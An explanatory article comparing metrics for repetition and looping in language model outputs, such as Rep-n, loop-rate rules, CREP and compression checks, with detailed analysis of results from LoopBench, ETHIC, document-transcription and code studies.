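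For this reason, a test of any method that suppresses repetition should include tasks where repetition is correct. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which studies a way to block word-for-word loops during generation, includes three groups of such prompts: structured formats, text that has to repeat itself, and exact copying. Comparisons between models should also account for format, because if one model answers in tables and another in paragraphs, a difference in Rep-2 may be due only to the tables.

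### Averages

A model with a mean Rep-4 of 5.9% may score 5.9% on every response without bothering any reader, or it may score 1% on 95 of 100 responses and 99% on the other five, where it loops completely.

Published results also show mismatches between average scores and loop rates, though smaller ones. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies pruned models, which are made smaller by deleting part of the network. It reports the average Rep-n (confusingly labeled "Unique n-gram") and the loop rate for each model after retraining it in several ways. For a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, adding one anti-repetition method lowered the average Rep-3 from 13.28% to 12.87% but raised the loop rate from 7.3% to 7.8%. Two versions of a pruned Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same Rep-3, at 6.65% and 6.71%, but loop rates of 0.87% and 1.50%. These gaps are small enough that chance could explain some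 of them, but a reader still couldn't have worked out either number from the other.

### The same thought in new words

Scores based on counting words cannot detect a thought repeated in different words. For example, these three sentences say roughly the same thing without using any word twice, so their Rep-1 is zero: "The bridge opened in 1932. Traffic first crossed it that year. Nobody had driven over before then."

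Reasoning models can repeat the same line of reasoning many times. Pipis and colleagues describe OpenThinker3-1.5B trying to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, but then made a mistake about the last digit and reached a contradiction. It went back, derived the 18 again, and made the same mistake, which led to the same contradiction. It did this five more times before a different error led it down another path.

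Measures of meaning have not worked well as a remedy so far. Shaib and colleagues tested a score based on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of the words instead of the words themselves. The score barely varied between sources and did not separate human summaries from machine-written ones. It measured similarity between texts, so a version designed to measure similarity within one long text might do better. Duan and colleagues had more success using the looping model's own internal states, but outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models.

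### Counting long n-grams

Because average scores hide loops, many researchers use a rule that labels each response as looping or not. The loop rate is the share of responses that the rule flags. Pipis and colleagues flag a response if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive tokens) occurs in it at least 20 times.

It takes some time for a loop to meet this condition. If the model repeats a cycle of p tokens, a given 30-gram starts once in every cycle. Its 20th occurrence starts 19 cycles after the first and takes another 30 tokens to complete, so the loop must run for

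19p + 30 tokens

For a rule that requires an n-gram to occur k times, the formula is (k − 1)p + n. The next table compares the main rule with two others. Pipis and colleagues apply a looser version to instruction-tuned models, requiring only 10 occurrences because those models write shorter responses. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) requires a 10-gram to occur three times, evenly spaced, within 100 tokens.

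| Length of the repeated cycle | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 10 times | 10-gram, 3 times within 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 220 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 tokens | 1,930 | 930 | never |
| 500 tokens | 9,530 | 4,530 | never |

Pipis and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 30,000 tokens. If a model started repeating a 500-token block after 21,000 tokens, it would write the block 18 times and reach the limit before the rule flagged the loop. The rule therefore undercounts long cycles and loops that start late. It also misses loops in which a detail keeps changing. If each number counts as one token, the "Volans" list never repeats a 30-gram, however long it runs.

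The main rule is deliberately strict to avoid false positives. When Pipis and colleagues tried a looser rule, a 10-gram occurring 10 times, the share of responses flagged for QwQ-32B rose from 4% under the main rule to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false positives, such as an algebra solution that needed the expression (33/(2√14))y many times. Requiring 40 occurrences of the 10-gram brought the share down to 6%.

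The choice of rule can also change a comparison between models. Under the main rule, which requires 20 occurrences, 76% of greedy responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped, compared with 37% from a 32-billion-parameter one. When Pipis and colleagues raised the requirement to 60, the figures fell to 72% and 22%, and the ratio between them rose from about 2 to more than 3. The larger model's loops may have had longer cycles or started later, so that fewer reached 60 repetitions before the limit.

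The 10-gram rule in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* is instead meant to catch repetition early, because the paper analyzes a model's internal state around the point where repetition starts. Three copies are enough to mark that point, but they don't show that the model is stuck, since it might write something new on the next line.

Duan and colleagues based one of their thresholds on the task itself. They count a run of repeating digits as a loop if the length of the repeating unit times the number of consecutive copies exceeds 500 tokens, because none of their problems requires more than 500 digits. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats "142857" indefinitely, so the rule must not count a correct answer to 500 places as a loop. This kind of threshold is hard to improve on where it applies, but few tasks have a known maximum amount of legitimate repetition.

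### Measuring how much of the text a loop covers

The 30-gram rule is useless for short outputs. In a text of 100 tokens it could detect only cycles of up to three tokens. Lee and colleagues, whose models wrote 100-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, used a rule based on coverage instead. Their loop rate, CREP (short for "coverage-based repetition"), is the share of texts in which one repeated segment covers at least 30%. The algorithm does the following for each text:

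1. It finds the most frequent run of r tokens, starting with r = 4, and records every position where that run begins. If the run occurs only once, the algorithm moves on to the next r.
2. It measures the gaps between successive positions. The most common gap is the period of the loop.
3. It finds the first two occurrences separated by that gap and takes everything from the start of one to the start of the next. This is the full repeated segment.
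4. It measures how much of the output copies of that segment cover.
5. It repeats these steps for every r up to 16, keeps the highest coverage and flags the text if the result is at least 30%.

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens of ordinary prose and then the same ten-token sentence four times. At r = 4, the most frequent run comes from the repeated sentence and begins at, say, positions 61, 71, 81 and 91. The gaps are all 10, so the segment is tokens 61 to 70, and its four copies cover 40% of the text. Rebuilding the segment in step 3 matters most when the segment is longer than 16 tokens, the longest run the algorithm tries. If a 40-token sentence occurs twice in a 200-token text, its two copies cover 40% of the text. Without step 3, the algorithm would count only two copies of a 16-token run, which cover 16%, and would classify the text as normal.

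The paper is inconsistent about step 4. Its formula divides by the length of the whole text, but its description of the algorithm refers to coverage of the "remaining output". If a model writes 80 ordinary tokens and then a ten-token sentence twice, the two copies make up 20% of the whole text, but the second copy makes up 100% of the text after the first. Comparing new results with the published ones would require knowing which version produced the published results.

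If coverage means a share of the whole text, CREP makes nearly the opposite errors from the 30-gram rule. It flags a 100-token text in which a 15-token sentence occurs twice, though the sentence could be a refrain or a restated question. It misses a loop that fills the last 8,000 tokens of a 30,000-token response, even if the model has written the same ten tokens 800 times, because the loop covers only 27% of the text. CREP is therefore sensible for short texts of similar length but poor for long reasoning. Like the 30-gram rule, it also struggles with loops in which a detail changes on every pass, because the rebuilt segment includes the detail and later copies don't match it.

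### Compressing the end of the output

Compression programs save space by replacing a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so a loop shrinks to a small fraction of its size. Van Strien's check uses zlib, a common compression library, to compress the last 500 characters of any output of at least 3,000 characters. It flags the output if the compressed version is less than 0.3 times the original size. (This ratio is the inverse of the one that Shaib and colleagues use, so a lower value means more repetition.) The last 500 characters of the looping page about the quick brown fox shrank to 58 bytes, a ratio of 0.116.

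Compressing only the end of the text makes the check more sensitive. A transcription model often copies most of a page correctly before it gets stuck, so if the program compressed the whole text, the correct part would make the loop harder to detect.

The check caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. This somewhat overstates its accuracy, because van Strien chose the thresholds using the same pages. When he chose them using all but one of the models and tested them on the remaining one, the check caught 99.6% of loops but wrongly flagged 143 pages. On a second collection, with books, an encyclopedia and typescripts, it caught 392 of 412 loops and wrongly flagged 75 pages. About one in six of its flags there was wrong, even though it flagged only a small share of the normal pages.

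Most of the false flags that van Strien read were tables with padding or rows of empty cells, which compress as well as a loop does. The misses included counting loops, such as "779. S", "780. E", "781. S", where the changing numbers keep the text from compressing enough to be flagged. If the repeated passage is longer than 500 characters, the tail contains no complete copy of it to compare with another, so a reasoning model that repeats whole paragraphs would often pass. Lengthening the tail would help, but it would also take in more of the normal text before the loop.

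### Checking whether the model hit its limit

A model that never escapes a loop stops only at its output limit, so the simplest check is whether the output reached that limit. Many services return this information with each response. When only the text is available, van Strien suggests checking whether two or more outputs in a batch tie for the highest token count. Transcriptions of normal pages vary in length, so a tie almost certainly marks the limit. In 20 sets of transcriptions, this method used server-reported token counts to find all 768 pages that had hit the limit, with no false positives.

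The method works less well when someone has to recount the tokens from saved text, because a tokenizer may divide the finished text differently from how the model generated it. For one model, requiring the recount to match the limit exactly missed 9 of 84 looped pages, while allowing a margin of eight tokens caught them all. Across 19 sets, the margin still missed 28 of 749. Those 28 were extreme loops, such as one character repeated thousands of times, which the tokenizer packed into far fewer tokens than the model had used.

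A response that reaches the token limit was cut off, but not necessarily because of repetition. In a collection of historical newspapers, 190 pages reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half were loops. The others had more text than the limit allowed. A looped page needs another attempt or another model, while a page with too much text needs a higher limit. The check is most reliable when the limit is far above the length of any normal answer. Unlike every other rule here, it ignores wording, so it can catch a model that keeps rephrasing one thought until it reaches the limit.

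Combining several checks reduces false flags. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes a response as a loop only if it has few distinct tokens for its length, compresses strongly and runs to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. One set of its prompts asks for data in a strict format with field names that recur legitimately, so repetition alone would be weak evidence of a loop. The length requirement also removes the length bias in the distinct-token measure, because all responses that meet it are almost exactly the same length.

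Each added condition also creates new ways to miss a loop. If a model repeats itself for 2,000 tokens and then stops, the rule misses the loop because the output is too short to meet the length condition. A model that keeps rewording the same idea may also escape detection because its text looks varied. Requiring every condition suits an experiment in which most loops are severe and a false alarm would confuse the results. Someone cleaning a large archive of transcriptions would probably do better to flag anything suspicious and check it again.

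### When to use a mean score and when to use a loop rate

Mean Rep-4 measures mild repetition better than a loop rate does. It captures stock phrases and copied sentences that never turn into loops, and it can detect a small change in every response, which a loop rate misses. Comparing means is useful only when the texts are similar in length and format and there is a human baseline.

A loop rate measures how often a model fails outright by getting stuck in repetition. It suits long reasoning and large batches of documents, where one loop can use as many tokens as dozens of normal answers. It should be reported with the exact detection rule and the output limit, since a longer limit gives the model more opportunity to loop and the rule more text in which to find copies. Reporting the mean repetition score as well takes little extra work, because both numbers can be calculated from the same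 outputs. If a large model has a lower mean score than a small one but the same loop rate, it has improved only on ordinary repetition.

A model that never loops in a test may still loop on other problems. A model with a true loop rate of 9.5% has a 5% chance of completing 30 independent problems without a loop. Ruling out a rate above 0.14% with 95% confidence takes about 2,165 problems without a loop, which is the number of pages in van Strien's main test. Duan and colleagues found no loops from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1 on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, but both models looped on some of the 700 problems in LoopBench.

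## GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open-weight models on long documents

Few researchers have applied Rep-n and Rep-r to both proprietary and open-weight models. *ETHIC* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) did so for nine models that had to read long documents and give long answers. The benchmark was mainly designed to test whether models use the whole document. GPT-4o judged whether each 512-token piece of text was needed to answer the question. On average, answering ETHIC's questions required 91% of the text, compared with 10% to 56% for six earlier benchmarks. Such questions often require long answers, which give a model more opportunity to repeat itself.

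### The two tasks

The repetition scores cover two of ETHIC's four tasks. In the recalling task, a model lists every item of a given kind in a document.

| Documents | Number | Average tokens | Items to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 100 | 76,812 | Names of characters |
| UK parliamentary debates | 229 | 28,524 | Names of people |
| Sets of medical abstracts | 230 | 29,037 | Numbers of people |
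| Sets of legal cases | 103 | 59,938 | Numbers in legal citations |

The answer is a bare list separated by commas or semicolons. To make the answer key, GPT-4o listed the items in pieces of up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers merged these lists and removed duplicates. The key agreed closely with human checks, at 95% to 99%. The accuracy score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model listed):

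F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the summarizing task, the model receives the same documents divided into sections and writes a "concise, one-page summary" of each under its own header. GPT-4o then grades the summaries from 1 to 5.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so differences in temperature do not explain the gaps they found between proprietary and open-weight models, though they might explain those in Duan and colleagues' main comparison. Greedy decoding probably also raised the scores above what ordinary users would have seen.

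In the instructions published with their code, Lee, Yoon and colleagues use YaRN with Qwen2.5 only for inputs above 32,768 tokens. YaRN is a method for extending the length of text a model can handle. This difference in setup applies to both sizes of Qwen2.5, so it affects comparisons with other model families more than the comparison between the two sizes.

### Accuracy and repetition

| Model | Recalling (F1) | Summarizing (1–5) |
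|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.4% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.7% | 2.4 |
| GLM4-9B | 18.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 11.7% | 2.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the two most accurate models on the recalling task, had the lowest and highest Rep-n of the nine models, at 27.9% and 90.9%. Rep-r ranged from 43.0% to 67.7% across the nine.

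Three families include a larger and a smaller model: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 with 72 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 70 and 8 billion. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. In all three families, the larger model was more accurate at recall and at least as good at summarizing. But which model repeated more depended on both the family and the repetition score used. GPT-4o, for example, had a higher Rep-n than GPT-4o mini.

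Lee, Yoon and colleagues conclude that degeneration remains a critical problem "even for bigger models". The figures show that a larger model can score worse than a smaller one, but whether those scores reflect degeneration depends on what the models repeated and whether the task called for repetition.

### What the scores were counting

Lee, Yoon and colleagues give the formulas for both scores but do not state the value of n or whether they counted words or tokens. On any one text, Rep-r is at least as high as Rep-2, and Rep-n hardly ever rises as n increases. If n is 2 or higher, a model with a Rep-n of 90.9% should therefore have a Rep-r of about 91% or more on the same text, but no model in the study had a Rep-r above 67.7%. Either n was 1 or, more likely, the two scores describe different texts, with the Rep-n figures coming from the lists and the Rep-r figures from the summaries.

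A list's repetition score depends heavily on n. If n is 1, commas alone can give a long list of different names a score of nearly 50% when each name is one token, about 33% when each is two tokens, and 25% when each is three. Gemini's 27.9% could then come from an almost perfect list. If n is 4, the same score would mean that Gemini repeated whole stretches of its answer.

GPT-4o's score is harder to explain by punctuation. A Rep-n of 90.9% means that ten of every 11 n-grams repeat an earlier one. If the figure is a simple average over responses, a few severe loops could not have produced it, because no response can score above 100% and so more than four-fifths of them must have scored above 50%. But if the researchers pooled the responses or weighted them by length, a few very long loops could account for most of the repetition.

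### Repeats that the prompt may have invited

The prompt for books asks for "every unique character name". The other three prompts, which cover 562 of the 662 documents, omit the word "unique". The debate prompt asks for "every real name that refers to a person", and the legal prompt asks for every number in the citation names. A model could reasonably read either as a request to list every mention. All the name prompts tell the model to split full names into separate words, so a surname shared by two family members appears twice.

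Suppose 60 people are each named 11 times in a debate. The table shows three possible responses, with each name counted as one unit and commas ignored. The F1 scores apply if the scoring program removes duplicates.

| Response | Names written | Different names | Rep-1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 15 names and stops | 15 | 15 | 0% | 40% |
| Lists 15 names, then writes the last one 150 more times | 165 | 15 | 90.9% | 40% |
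| Writes down every mention of every name | 660 | 60 | 90.9% | 100% |

The second response is a loop and the third follows the prompt literally, but they have the same Rep-1. The first has the best repetition score because it stopped early. Smaller models may have scored better for the same reason if they tended to write short, incomplete lists, which would make a larger model look worse for completing more of the task.

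The example also shows how GPT-4o could have both the highest Rep-n and the second-best accuracy. If the scoring program treated duplicates as wrong answers, the third response would have a precision of 1 in 11 and an F1 of 16.7%. GPT-4o averaged 49.5%, so the program probably ignored duplicates and did not lower the model's score for repetition.

GPT-4o's accuracy in each subject gives some idea of which response it resembled. On debates its F1 was 69.6%, which requires finding at least 53% of the right names even if the model lists no wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore can't usually have got stuck near the start of a debate list, though it may have looped after listing most of the names. On legal cases its F1 was only 11.7%, so early loops could have been much more common. It could also have copied the wrong numbers, since legal documents are full of paragraph numbers, which the prompt excludes.

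Some of the smaller models' results look more like outright failure. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 21.4% on books but 1.5% on debates, although the debates were less than half as long. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 13.9% to 1.0%. A model that kept repeating one name would score about that badly, but so would one that answered "None", which the prompt allows when a document contains no names.

Gemini's result is the best evidence that much of GPT-4o's repetition was avoidable. With the same prompts, Gemini found more of the right items and its Rep-n was less than a third of GPT-4o's, so the tasks didn't require a score anywhere near GPT-4o's 90.9%. The gap of 63 percentage points is also too large to be explained by small differences in counting. However, GPT-4o may have repeated itself partly because it followed the prompt literally, rather than because it failed to stop.

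### Repetition in the summaries

The Rep-r scores are harder to interpret because no model scored low enough to show how much repetition the task itself requires. The lowest score was 43.0%, and Lee, Yoon and colleagues do not report a score for people writing the same summaries. A document with ten sections calls for about ten pages of text on one subject, with the same characters or legal terms throughout and a nearly identical header on each page. A careful person writing a summary of that length might also score 40% or more.

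A comparison with older models suggests some progress. Li and colleagues' small GPT-2 models had Rep-r scores between 73% and 88% on continuations of 128 tokens. If the ETHIC scores come from the summaries, all nine models scored lower than GPT-2 on texts that were probably much longer, even though length raises the score. Part of the difference may come from the task, because a summary can draw on a source, unlike an open-ended continuation.

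Lee, Yoon and colleagues also examined where in a document GPT-4o mini's summaries went wrong. Quality was highest for the opening sections and declined toward the end. They suggest that the model's earlier summaries affect its later ones, making errors more likely as the answer grows. This would fit a gradual increase in repetition, but it can't be the whole explanation, because summaries of the opening sections also got worse as documents got longer. The model had written little or nothing before those summaries, so their decline must have come from the length of the input.

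The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of long inputs from those of long outputs, and they propose doing so by holding one constant while varying the other. Without that test, the high repetition scores could reflect trouble reading long documents, trouble writing long answers, or both.

### Newer models

All nine models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Rep-r seems to have been used little on newer models, but Rep-n is still common. In *VideoSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) applied Rep-n to ten open-weight models that describe videos, again with greedy decoding. Following Yao and colleagues, they set n to 1. They also report a repetition rate, the share of descriptions in which at least one five-token sequence occurs more than once. The table gives results for seven of the models when each received eight still frames per video.

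| Video model | Language model inside it | Rep-1 | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Qwen2 | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36% | 8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 36% | 9% |
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 65% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Vicuna-7B | 42% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | Qwen1.5-32B | 35% | 18% |
| ShareGPT4Video | Llama-3-8B | 58% | 91% |

Whether the larger model looks better again depends on the score. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B has a lower Rep-1 than the 7-billion-parameter version but a higher repetition rate. The two also contain different language models, so they differ in more than size. Three other models all contain Qwen3-8B, yet their repetition rates range from 8% to 65%. That spread must have a cause other than language model size, such as later training.

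Only 3% of LLaVA-Video-7B's descriptions repeated a five-token sequence, but its Rep-1 was still 32%. If ETHIC used n = 1, Gemini's 27.9% may therefore include little or no degenerate repetition. The repetition rate counts one repeated phrase the same as an endless loop, so ShareGPT4Video's 91% does not measure how often the model looped.

ETHIC has no human comparison, but one is possible where reference answers exist. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) calculated Rep-3 for programs written by language models and for human solutions to the same problems. The human code had almost no repetition, while the code from most of the models had a significant amount.

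Comparing generations of models on Rep-1 would be misleading because newer models write more, and longer texts reuse more words. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared texts that 13 models generated in 2024 or 2026. The 2026 models wrote much longer answers, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3, had notably low ratios of distinct words to total words. That ratio is one minus Rep-1, so both would look more repetitive than the terse GPT-3.5 even if they never looped. In both years, 12% to 14% of the texts that Mistral's models wrote about health misinformation contained repetition loops, so Mistral's newer models showed no clear improvement on that topic.

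There is less evidence on long inputs. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open-weight model, repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long task in Chinese. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In another set of three attempts, the model did not repeat itself, which would happen about half the time if the true rate were 20%.

Google's later models have trouble finishing some long-document tasks. *Oolong* (2025) is a benchmark whose questions, like ETHIC's, require nearly all of the input. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of reasoning tokens before answering in 64% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 45%. When the input was twice as long, Gemini 3 Pro ran out in only 11.8% of cases. The benchmark does not measure repetition, so it is unclear whether the models were looping or ran out of tokens while working through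 thousands of lines one at a time.

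## Loop rates in reasoning, document transcription and code

How often a model loops depends heavily on the task. In Duan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% to 7% of LoopBench's problems but on none of 230 problems from two ordinary benchmarks. Loop rates measured since 2025 run from zero to 100%, and some of the highest come from tests designed to provoke loops.

### What LoopBench asks for

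LoopBench has 100 problems in each of seven tasks. Three tasks are arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots), usually to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, paths through grids with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce from one another's statements. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the problems and kept only those that needed long solutions, typically more than 100 steps. Every prompt tells the model not to skip any steps, which rules out most short answers.

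The benchmark counts loops of digits separately from loops of statements, where one or more whole sentences repeat. gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, produced a digit loop when it had to write 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. It worked through the division and correctly found that the digits repeat every 192 places. But when it wrote out the answer, it repeated an incorrect cycle of 25 digits and continued far past the 250th place.

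Qwen3-32B produced a statement loop on a puzzle about twelve people who each either lie or tell the truth. It found the puzzle's only two consistent solutions, but then wrote that such puzzles normally have one answer, so it must have made a mistake, and repeated that passage over and over.

Some LoopBench problems have no solution. One is a Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks in which disks 1 and 2 may each move only once. The smallest disk would have to go straight to the target rod, and the next disk could never join it there without landing on a smaller one. Another puzzle puts numbers on the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube. Opposite corners must add up to 34, which makes the total 272, but each cubic face must add up to 68, which makes the total 136. Duan and colleagues print both puzzles among their examples of loops. A model can therefore loop on LoopBench because no answer exists,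 and the published rates do not separate these cases from loops on solvable problems.

The rule could flag a correct answer as a loop on at least one of Duan and colleagues' sample problems. Despite the 500-digit threshold, the problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the rule would flag if each zero is one token.

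### LoopBench rates

The table covers 13 of the 32 models and modes that Duan and colleagues tested. They ran the first six through an API, a connection to a company's servers, with reasoning mode switched on. They ran the rest on their own machines. They used 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Weights | Digit loops | Statement loops | LoopBench total | SuperGPQA total |
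|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | private | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | private | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | public | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | private | 14.0% | 1.1% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | private | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | public | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | public | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% | 0% |
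| gpt-oss-20B | public | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | public | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 1.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | public | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | public | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-base (base) | public | 20.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | public | 17.9% | 0% | 17.9% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 6.7% of LoopBench's problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7.4%, both with the reasoning mode off. The other API models ranged from 8.3% to 23.4% across both modes, and the twelve open-weight reasoning models from 15.4% to 62.0%. Base and instruction-tuned models fell between 15.6% and 25.3%. Statement loops account for most of the highest totals. The four older DeepSeek distillations, which were trained on text written by a larger reasoning model, had statement loops on 25% to 45% of problems,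 while no API model exceeded 5%.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes MiMo-V2-Flash, publish their models' weights, although Duan and colleagues call all the API models closed-source. DeepSeek-Chat, the non-reasoning version, looped on 58 of the 700 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same mode looped on 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Private weights therefore do not explain why some models loop less.

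Sampling settings explain part of the gap. The open-weight models ran at a temperature of 0.6 in the main comparison, while the default for Claude and Gemini is 1. When Duan and colleagues ran the open-weight models at 1, the median loop rate for the twelve reasoning models fell from 36% to 19%, not far above the API models' median of 14%. At that temperature, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on only 3.6% of problems, less than Claude Opus 4.1. The open-weight models had a mild repetition penalty at every temperature, which probably kept their rates down.

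Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no loops on two ordinary benchmarks, SuperGPQA and the 2025 AIME (a competition for American high-school students). This is compatible with a true loop rate of up to 1.3%. In the main comparison, the highest rates among the open-weight reasoning models were 7.5% on SuperGPQA and 10% on the AIME, or three problems out of 30. At a temperature of 0.1, the highest rates were 13.5% on SuperGPQA and 20% on the AIME.

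At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced digit loops on 51% of LoopBench problems. Only 43% of the problems are arithmetic, so some of the loops must have come from the puzzles, perhaps where the model was listing grid coordinates or disk moves.

### Document transcription

Transcription is a better guide to everyday use, because nobody chose the pages to cause loops. In van Strien's November 2026 comparison, 19 of 26 models looped at least once, and the worst looped on more than 6% of the 2,165 pages. Across 19 sets of transcriptions, 749 of about 41,000 page transcriptions looped (1.8%). In his second collection, 412 of 7,650 outputs looped (5.4%).

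*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) measured loops in transcriptions of 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including legal documents and 50 handwriting samples. It counted a page as looped if the model reached its output limit and its transcription contained repeated passages. The paper's accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and combines character-level and phrase-level agreement with the correct text.

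| Model before retraining | Loop rate | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 0.6% | 0.549 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 2.4% | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 5.7% | 0.829 |
| dots.ocr | 6.9% | 0.738 |
| GLM-OCR | 11.7% | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 22.0% | 0.196 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34.0% | 0.214 |

Loop rates, including those of the versions that Cardoso and colleagues retrained, ranged from 0.2% (one page) to 52%. The models that looped most were also the least accurate, but loops explain only part of their low accuracy. Even if every looped page from DeepSeek-OCR scored zero, the other 78% of its pages must have averaged only about 0.25. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct looped on only three pages and still transcribed poorly.

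The one model in both studies, dots.ocr, looped on 84 of van Strien's 2,165 pages (3.9%) and on 6.9% of the Portuguese pages. These rates are fairly close, given that the tests used different documents and output limits.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but reported only their accuracy, not their loop rates.

Even a low loop rate can waste a lot of computation. Suppose a normal page takes 1,000 tokens and 2% of pages loop until they reach the output limit of 16,384. The looping pages then account for a quarter of all the tokens the model generates. Each loop also takes up server memory that other pages could have used, which slows down everything running alongside it. Cardoso and colleagues found that a single looping request could nearly double the computing time and cost of a group of requests.

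### Code

*Code Copycat Conundrum* covers 19 open-weight code models released between January 2023 and April 2024. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found 10,399 repetitive pieces of generated code. Of these repetitive pieces, 9,346 (89.9%) exceeded the token limit. The main test had 24,681 programs, generated by the 19 models on 1,299 tasks. If the preliminary analysis covered the same programs, 42% of them contained repetition and 38% were both repetitive and too long.

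The limit was only 512 tokens, so reaching it is much weaker evidence of a loop than filling 16,384 tokens with one sentence. Many of the models were base models, which often keep generating text after finishing the requested function. One printed example defines the same function several times. Greedy decoding probably made this more common.

On Python tasks, the models' average Rep-3 ranged from 4.4% for WizardCoder-15B to 47.2% for CodeLlama-13B, compared with 3.3% for human solutions. The share of repeated lines ranged from 1.3% to 35.7%, compared with 0.5% for human solutions. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It halved Rep-3 for CodeLlama-13B, to 23.8%, but tripled it for the largest DeepSeekCoder model, from 11.5% to 35.5%.

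Eighteen of the 19 models repeated less in Java than in Python when given nearly the same set of problems. CodeLlama-13B's Rep-3, for example, was 43.1% in Python and 16.9% in Java. One possible reason is that a closing brace marks the end of a Java method, while Python has no equivalent marker.

All of these models are now more than two years old, and the results say little about how often current coding models repeat themselves.

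### Estimating rare repetition

If a model falls into extreme repetition on one prompt in 2,500, an ordinary test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. Eshra and colleagues use RareTrap, a method that reaches these rare cases in stages.

RareTrap first defines a pool of prompts to search. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To build a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers, uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space of a small surrogate model, and takes the token nearest to each point. The prompts are gibberish, usually in a mixture of scripts. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce related prompts, so RareTrap can search near a prompt that has already caused some repetition.

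The search then works as follows:

1. RareTrap tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 whose responses score highest for repetition.
2. It makes small random changes to those prompts and accepts a new prompt only if its response scores at least as high as the lowest of the 100. It continues until it has 1,000 prompts again.
3. It keeps the top 100 of these and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target score, which is 0.99 on the measure based on the diversity product.

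Each round narrows the pool to its top tenth, so the probability of extreme repetition is

0.1^(number of rounds) × share of the final set that reaches the target

For Qwen3-14B, used as its own surrogate, the cutoffs in the three rounds were 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65. After the third round, 41% of the prompts reached 0.99, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.41, or 0.041%. This took 3,700 responses, while random testing would need about a million prompts to find as many cases. However, the cases RareTrap finds are less informative because many descend from the same starting prompt.

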